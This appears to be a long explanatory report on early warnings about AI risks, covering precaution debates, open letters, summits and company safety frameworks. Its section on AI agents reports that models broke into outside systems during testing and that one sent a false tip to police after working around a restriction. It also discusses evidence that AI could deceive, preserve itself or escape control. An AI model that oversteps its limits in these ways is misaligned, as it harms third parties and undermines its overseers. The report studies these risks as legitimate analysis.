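Critics argue that precaution about nuclear power has caused deaths. Coal smoke harms people's hearts and lungs every day, while a reactor does serious harm mainly in rare accidents. If safety rules make reactors too expensive and utilities burn coal instead, the rules can cause more deaths than they prevent. One critic Hansen and Tickner discuss argues that the United States in effect stopped building reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and so became deeply dependent on fossil fuels.

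Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, officials had only rough estimates of the danger from nuclear reactors. A 1975 study put the chance of an accident like it at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. For a country with 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. The study also left out human error, which was a major cause of the 1979 accident.

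Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that the warnings about nuclear power were a false alarm. The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed that large releases of radiation were possible, and the American halt on new reactors was never an official ban. They also argue that the halt had more to do with money than with fear. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

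These dates make it hard to blame the accident for the whole decline. They are weaker evidence that regulation was not to blame, because safety rules were already adding to construction costs in the early 1970s. Hansen and Tickner discuss accidents, waste and the price of electricity, but not the deaths from coal smoke. Even a true warning can lead to a response that causes more deaths than it prevents, and a count of true and false alarms would not show this.

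The Internet developed under much lighter rules. Bommasani and colleagues note that its designers made their basic choices while it was still a government project, thinking more of isolated systems than of a worldwide network. An early warning came in 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program disrupted thousands of computers, by some estimates a tenth of all those connected. The US government soon funded a center to coordinate responses to such attacks. This was useful preparation, but the basic design did not change, and criminals have exploited its weaknesses ever since. Light regulation also let people start new services without asking permission. Strict rules in 1988 might have prevented the damage, but also the benefits of these services, which have probably been much larger.

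Congress acted early on another digital danger with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies had warned that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of music, and perfect copies of those copies. The act required the recorders to block copies of copies, and it put a royalty on the machines and blank media. But digital tape never caught on with consumers, and the act did not cover ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either. That year Napster, a service for sharing music files, let millions of people copy music for free.

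The record companies were right that digital copying would threaten their sales, but Congress regulated the wrong machine. Legislators needed to know which technology people would use to make copies, and almost nobody knew that in 1992. More evidence that copying was dangerous would not have helped them.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it initially published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own model of the same size in August.

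No wave of harm followed the release of GPT-2. The staged release cannot explain this, because anyone could download the full model after November. OpenAI's warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself but early about language models in general, because spammers and propagandists later used much better models in the ways it had described. The downside of the staged release was small, mainly that researchers who wanted the full model had to wait nine months.

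Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later joined Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark thinks forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He considers this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. By 2024, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20, so a law that treated such models as dangerous would have been out of date within five years.

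Clark also warns that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. The guidelines on recombinant DNA are a counterexample, although a funding agency can relax its own guidelines more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. He still supports OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the abilities and social effects of AI more systematically. *GPT2 five years on* also quotes him as preferring a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one future.

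The next major warning concerned elections. In January 2024, with votes due in dozens of countries, about 1,500 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum cited AI as a reason. Some fakes did appear, including calls later that month that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers found no good evidence that AI fakes changed the result of a major election that year. Meta reported that AI content on politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the main elections.

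Precautions may have helped a little. Twenty technology companies promised in February to work against deceptive AI content in elections, and American regulators declared robocalls with AI voices illegal. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But people who wanted such images could use other tools, including open-weight models that did not refuse these requests.

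A likelier explanation is that propagandists did not need convincing fakes. They could already mislead people with old photographs, edited clips and lies, and most voters' loyalties are hard to change. The prediction that AI fakes would swing an election was therefore largely a false alarm for 2024. This does not show that later elections are safe, because the tools have improved and fact-checkers count only the fakes they find.

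### Hacking and unauthorized actions by AI agents

Warnings about AI-assisted hacking have proved more accurate. Researchers have predicted since at least 2018 that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and let less skilled people carry them out. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still listed hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. They noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the company's early warning for cyberattacks. Google thought a version released within months might reduce the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more.

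Late that year, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. That campaign and the Firefox break-ins by an open-weight model in 2026 show that models have become able to carry out cyberattacks, as earlier warnings said they would. Epoch AI's data on cyber incidents do not show the widespread damage that was also predicted.

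Precautions could explain part of this difference. Developers block many requests for help with attacks, and defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Criminals may also be slow to change methods that already make money, and incident counts miss attacks that victims don't notice or report. Nobody has worked out how much each of these explanations contributes. If defenders are ahead mainly because the strongest models are closed, the advantage may last only until open-weight models catch up.

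The oldest of these warnings is that AI systems might take actions their makers never authorized. In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system with a goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help with most goals. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026), a short review of his paper and other early writing, finds that two of the best-known works were mostly right about what kind of problem to expect but mostly wrong about what kind of technology. The review is weak evidence, because an AI model wrote the assessments and the person who published them had not checked them.

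After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also entered outside computer systems without permission during security testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the Internet. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and did not hide what they had done. The company thought they were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack.

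Anthropic's October disclosures make that less reassuring, because they include incidents outside hacking exercises. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In most of the reported cases, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

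The damage seems to have been slight. Anthropic's precautions failed to stop the model from sending the mistaken tip, but ordinary spam protection kept it from reaching the police and wasting detectives' time. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. The early warnings were therefore right that agents would exceed their instructions, though the incidents so far look more like excessive persistence than an attempt to gain power.

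The more extreme warning, that people could permanently lose control of AI, remains unresolved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and calls the evidence "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the studies used artificial situations, and none gave strong grounds for predicting behavior in real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

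The related warning about biological weapons is also unresolved, because no known attack has depended on AI.

### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

When people take precautions after a warning and the harm doesn't occur, they can't see whether the precautions prevented it or the danger was never real.

| | Effective precautions | No precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | No harm | Harm |
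| The danger was not real | No harm | No harm |

If people took precautions, a period without harm may reveal little about whether a danger was real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people think there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A real danger would have a 90% chance of causing visible harm within five years if nobody took precautions, but only a 10% chance if people did. After five years without harm, the chance that the danger was real falls to about 4% without precautions, but only to about 28% with them.

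Supporters of precaution can claim any uneventful year as a success, even if the precautions did nothing. They need some evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Such evidence exists for ozone, because scientists can measure the chemical reactions that the treaty reduced. Where no such measurements exist, a comparison with places that took fewer precautions may help.

The Y2K bug shows how hard it can be to judge how much preparation a warning justified. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Programmers found and fixed faults, so the danger was real. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, had few serious failures too. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries used software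 that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

GPT-2's restriction could be compared with what happened after it ended, when the full model became public and the feared harm still did not follow. A developer could plan for such a comparison by releasing a model in stages and deciding beforehand what signs of misuse would halt the next release. For the gravest dangers, removing a safeguard to see whether it was needed would be reckless, but researchers can still test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, or count attacks that came close to succeeding.

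### Do false alarms reduce trust in later warnings?

Some people worry that mistaken warnings about AI will lead the public to ignore a correct one. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings, especially for tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared areas with different shares of false alarms from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas differ) in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

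This study measured deaths, not whether people took shelter, so its conclusion that false alarms had made people complacent was only an inference. Surveys that asked about behavior have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people had responded to the warning, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behavior.

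Surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they took protective action. However, almost 90% of warnings in the average respondent's county were false alarms, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

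In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms in the advice participants received. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

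Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) also concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding if they understand the basis for the warning. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can reduce trust, but not that a few will destroy it.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. A tornado warning comes from a public agency and proves right or wrong within hours, whereas AI warnings come from companies, researchers and campaigners with different interests, and some stay unresolved for decades. Listeners may also blame a whole field for one person's mistake.

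People may also count a warning as mistaken when it wasn't. The essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a hypothetical in which people take ever larger doses of an untested drug, and someone warns before each one that it might be unsafe. The first few doses do no harm, so the others stop listening, and then a larger dose kills them. The early warnings were only that a dose might be unsafe, so the harmless doses didn't prove them wrong.

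Whether people who give warnings deserve to lose credibility when no harm follows depends on how confident they were. Suppose someone warns about each of three doses of a drug, and all three turn out to be safe. If the person gave each dose a 10% chance of causing harm, the probability of this outcome was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so it is no reason for distrust. If the person gave each dose a 90% chance, the probability was only 0.1%, and listeners should doubt a fourth warning. People who warn about a new AI model can protect their credibility by stating a probability and a date, so that others can later tell a cautious warning from a wrong one.

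## What do early discussions achieve?

Early discussion of AI risks has led to international scientific reports, government testing of new models and written promises from companies. There is little evidence that it has slowed AI development or prevented any harm. Its effects are hard to isolate because the main discussions took place while new models and security incidents were also alarming governments.

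### How people discuss risks that have not appeared

Scenario writers describe one possible future step by step, so that readers can see who would have to decide what, and when. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, countries agree to slow AI development before the United States has serious rules of its own. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) later suggested that it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad. Writing events down in order exposes choices like this one, but it doesn't make the story likely. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full.

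The Delphi method collects expert opinion without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organizers show them how the group answered, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In a variant called the Policy Delphi, which suits questions with no correct answer, the organizers look for the reasons behind disagreements and don't push for consensus.

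Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi to study the future of European AI rules. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-nine people took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. In the first round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86% found strong global rules or institutions by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought them likely. To keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision.

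These percentages describe a small group. Only about one in seven of the invited experts took part, and at most three came from industry, so unsurprisingly 80% opposed continuing to rely on companies to regulate themselves. Ojanen and colleagues also let new people join in the second round and did not show anyone the full results of the first, so the study can't show whether the experts changed their minds after hearing each other's arguments. It did reveal a conflict in the experts' views. Several praised citizen participation in their comments, but the group put it last when they had to rank priorities.

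Crisis exercises test people's decisions more than their opinions. Officials or company staff play their own roles in an invented emergency while the organizers feed them news and deadlines. An AI exercise might begin with a report that a model has copied itself onto servers abroad, and the players would have to find out who has the power to shut those servers down. These exercises reveal gaps well, but somebody still has to fill them. In a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, American federal and state agencies rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic that began in China. The players were unsure which agency was in charge and found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. Both problems returned with COVID-19 a few months later.

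Summits and open letters rely on publicity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, lists three uses of a summit: sharing evidence, giving governments an occasion to announce something, and working out common rules. An open letter costs less than a summit and shows worried people how many others share their concern.

### The 2023 pause letter

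On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published the best-known open letter on AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, ways to identify AI-made content and liability for harm. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. Kahn (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI, which itself developed generative models.

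No major laboratory paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, on the institute's behalf, that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it is a reason not to assume that all 31,810 signatories supported a moratorium.

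Aguirre cites President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act as signs of progress since the letter. The Act can't have originated with the letter, because the European Commission had proposed it almost two years earlier. The letter may have contributed to the other two, but so may the release of ChatGPT a few months before it. The letter's best-supported effect is a large public argument about the risks of AI, which is what most of the interviewed signatories wanted.

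### The Bletchley summit and its successors

On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), all 28 participants, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed a declaration on the first day recognizing that frontier AI carried risks and that countries needed to work together on them. The chair's statement from the UK government (2023) records a more practical agreement on the second day, to support a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

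An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The AI Safety Institute, which provided the report's staff, describes it as an outcome of the Bletchley summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* continues the project. These reports are the clearest case of a discussion about AI risk producing something that would probably not otherwise exist, because the participants agreed on a task and a government paid people to do it. It is harder to establish whether the reports have changed any decisions.

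The summit deserves only part of the credit for the AI Safety Institute, which the British government later renamed the AI Security Institute. In early 2024 the institute reported that it had been operating for almost eight months, so it had started work, as a government task force, before the summit. It also reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced models before release. At Bletchley the government made the institute permanent. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, also lists an agreement there that governments would test models and developers would submit them.

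That agreement was voluntary, and companies have not always kept to it. One of the European experts in the Delphi study complained in 2024 that companies were not giving the British early access as promised. In September 2026, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the institute, but the institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

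The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, led to promises from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to manage risks better, be more accountable and tell outsiders more about their work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The summit added similar promises from other companies.

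Summits may also affect when governments act. President Biden signed his executive order two days before the Bletchley summit, which was a convenient occasion to announce it. The timing doesn't show that the summit caused the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement about AI and the economy. The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026) and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *'We are driving in the fog'*, 2026). They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and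 build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI toward helping people.

The organizers presented their uncertainty as a reason to start. One of them, Anton Korinek, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Another, Erik Brynjolfsson, had been puzzled by Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would have modest economic effects, but Acemoglu also signed the statement. Economists who disagree about the size of the change can therefore agree that it needs preparation. The statement proposes no particular law, budget or deadline, which helps explain its broad support but also makes it hard to credit any later policy to it.

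Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he accepts that AI will probably become radically more powerful but doubts that it will transform the economy by 2030. He also disliked that the letter's third sentence mentions job losses before gains in living standards. He argues that most economists believe technological progress does more good than harm, and that the public already hears plenty of bad news about AI.

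McAfee mainly objects to what he calls "upstream governance", which means building rules and institutions to steer a technology before anyone knows its effects. The effects may turn out to be mild. He points out that job postings for software roles had recently increased, and that companies using AI were adding workers faster than similar companies that used it less. Existing institutions may also be able to cope, and some new ones may do harm. He wonders how many people who signed the 2023 pause letter still think the pause would have been a good idea.

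McAfee then rewrote the statement. His version still tells leaders that they "must act now" to understand the economics of AI, but asks them to build the ability to respond quickly to problems as they come. So he supports early discussion and a good deal of preparation, and objects mainly to steering. One reader of his essay replied that this relies too much on Congress, which after more than a decade had still not dealt with the harm social media does to children. The economist John Cochrane has attacked the original statement from a position closer to McAfee's.

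### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two weeks later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

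The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause yet but wanted to be able to have one later. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer a slower pace. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Many researchers may already have thought it might, but now each could see that more than a thousand others agreed, including people at competing companies.

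The statement was also less of an employee revolt than it might appear. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

The request led to specific options, which Lifland and colleagues spent most of the following week drafting and published on August 5. Under one option, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for openly published safety work, leaving little for building stronger models. Another would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research until about nine months after training. These are drafts by an outside group, but they give critics something more specific to challenge than the word "pacing".

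Later events are harder to attribute. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. But Amodei said he had been convinced by the use of AI to improve AI and by OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in only a week before the employees published their statement, so the same event may explain both the statement and the support that followed.

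The US government has been less receptive. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. After the meeting, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not work with China on AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already accused American companies of fearmongering. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive. The warnings had put AI on the presidents' agenda, but the employees did not get what they had asked for.

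### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics think such discussions do damage even if nobody acts on them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. These critics argue that attention is limited, so people who worry about extinction will care less about biased hiring software or fake pornography.

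*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter.

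Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. This is the best evidence for the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher. Judging from the published figures, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them.

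The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about one danger makes people forget another. But they measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. They also did not examine governments or funders, who have fixed budgets and limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effect on official agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

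There is weak evidence both for and against the worry that discussing existential risk distracts people from present harms. California's SB 1047 largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, as Zoe Lofgren complained, but nobody knows whether legislators would otherwise have spent the time on those harms. The pause letter, by contrast, began its list of dangers with propaganda and the loss of jobs, and several of its demands, such as liability and independent audits, would also apply to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sensibly suggests that talk of existential risk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harm.

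### Did warnings help start the race?

The second, more serious objection to early discussion is that some people who hear warnings that AI could become dangerously powerful may decide to build it because they want that power.

Early warnings about nuclear weapons helped start the American program to build them. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany seemed interested, and recommending faster American research. The United States built the bomb, while the German project never came close. Einstein's letter was only one cause. A British report in 1941 probably did more to start the full American program, but it too was partly a response to fear of Germany.

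Early discussion of AI risk also played a part in founding or funding several of today's AI companies. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with DeepMind, which it had bought the year before. A group that left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

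Altman's remark is informal, and founders have reason to tell flattering stories about their motives. AI would also have advanced without these companies. In 2012 a university team showed that large neural networks recognized images far better than older methods, and technology companies immediately began hiring such researchers. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation for the recent boom: ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

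That explanation works well for the years after 2022 but less well for earlier ones. If fear of AI helped to create OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, then it had some part in ChatGPT and the investment that followed. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the charge, that warnings influenced who founded some of the leading companies and may have brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much.

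Warnings seem most likely to have this effect when they include the claim that whoever builds the technology first will control it. Ojanen and colleagues note that AI companies often use the idea of a race to argue against oversight, and Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for refusing to slow down. A call for all companies to slow down together gives a listener less reason to start another company. It could still encourage a government to race if officials hear only that AI will soon be extremely powerful.

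### Documented effects and hopes

The best-documented results of early discussion are the international scientific reports, the British institute's tests, the Seoul commitments and the draft rules that followed "Pacing the Frontier". Discussion also made the views of scattered experts visible, although people who sign a letter may not agree with all of it. The results were most concrete when participants gave someone a task and the means to do it, as at Bletchley. Discussion achieved least when participants asked competing companies or governments to give something up.

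Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization, although supporters of early warnings often hope that an alarmed public will push politicians to act. They also conclude that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. No one has shown that a summit or open letter prevented an attack, an accident or a dangerous release. Any such effect would depend on what companies and governments did after the discussion.

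## How do AI developers prepare for risks that have not appeared?

The leading AI developers prepare mainly by promising to add specific safeguards if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. They also release some models to a few users before the public, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. The promises have led to working safeguards, but each company sets its own thresholds for adding them and can rewrite those thresholds when they become inconvenient.

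### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise that lets a company decide how to respond to a danger before it has a finished product it badly wants to sell. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes every step of such a commitment, and biological weapons are the easiest example to follow.

The company starts by describing a way that serious harm could happen. In this case, someone with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological agent and then releases it. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions:

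- There is a plausible path from the model to the harm.
- Testers can measure the ability involved.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The last condition excludes many harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on AI companions. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under this framework because it did not meet the conditions, and now addresses it through usage rules for its products.

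The company then names the ability that the harm requires. OpenAI, for example, defines two levels of biological ability. A model has "High" ability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It has "Critical" ability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human involvement.

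OpenAI next decides which scores would suggest that a model has reached a given level of ability, then runs quick automated tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may ask for slower studies, such as a laboratory trial. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because tests can miss abilities.

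The company also decides which safeguards a model will need if it crosses a threshold. For High ability in biology, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release, and security against theft of the model's files. It promises to start work on these safeguards when a model seems likely to cross the threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Starting early leaves time to build a filter that takes months.

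The final step is to say what happens if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI will not release a model with High ability until they are. For Critical ability, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision at both levels and can reject the advisory group's recommendation, although a board committee oversees them.

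### The companies' frameworks compared

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's is broadly like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, with early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model becomes dangerous. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

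| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for biology | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats |
| Response | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as in 2025 | Have safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft |
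| Higher threshold for biology | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Enables experts to create a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a threat without human involvement |
| Response | Extend the same protections to more uses and propose policies to governments | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to meet the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry | May weaken safeguards if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |

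As written, OpenAI's promise is stricter at the higher threshold. In May 2026, the company confirmed in a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026) that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the framework.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The third version, in February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

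Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but uncertain results persuaded few of them. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

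These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. As in the earlier example of a country with a rival, the argument is persuasive where a rival's model would do the same damage anyway. It is weaker where the danger comes from the company's own model, because stopping that model removes a risk whatever rivals do. For example, the model might break into other organizations' computers during training.

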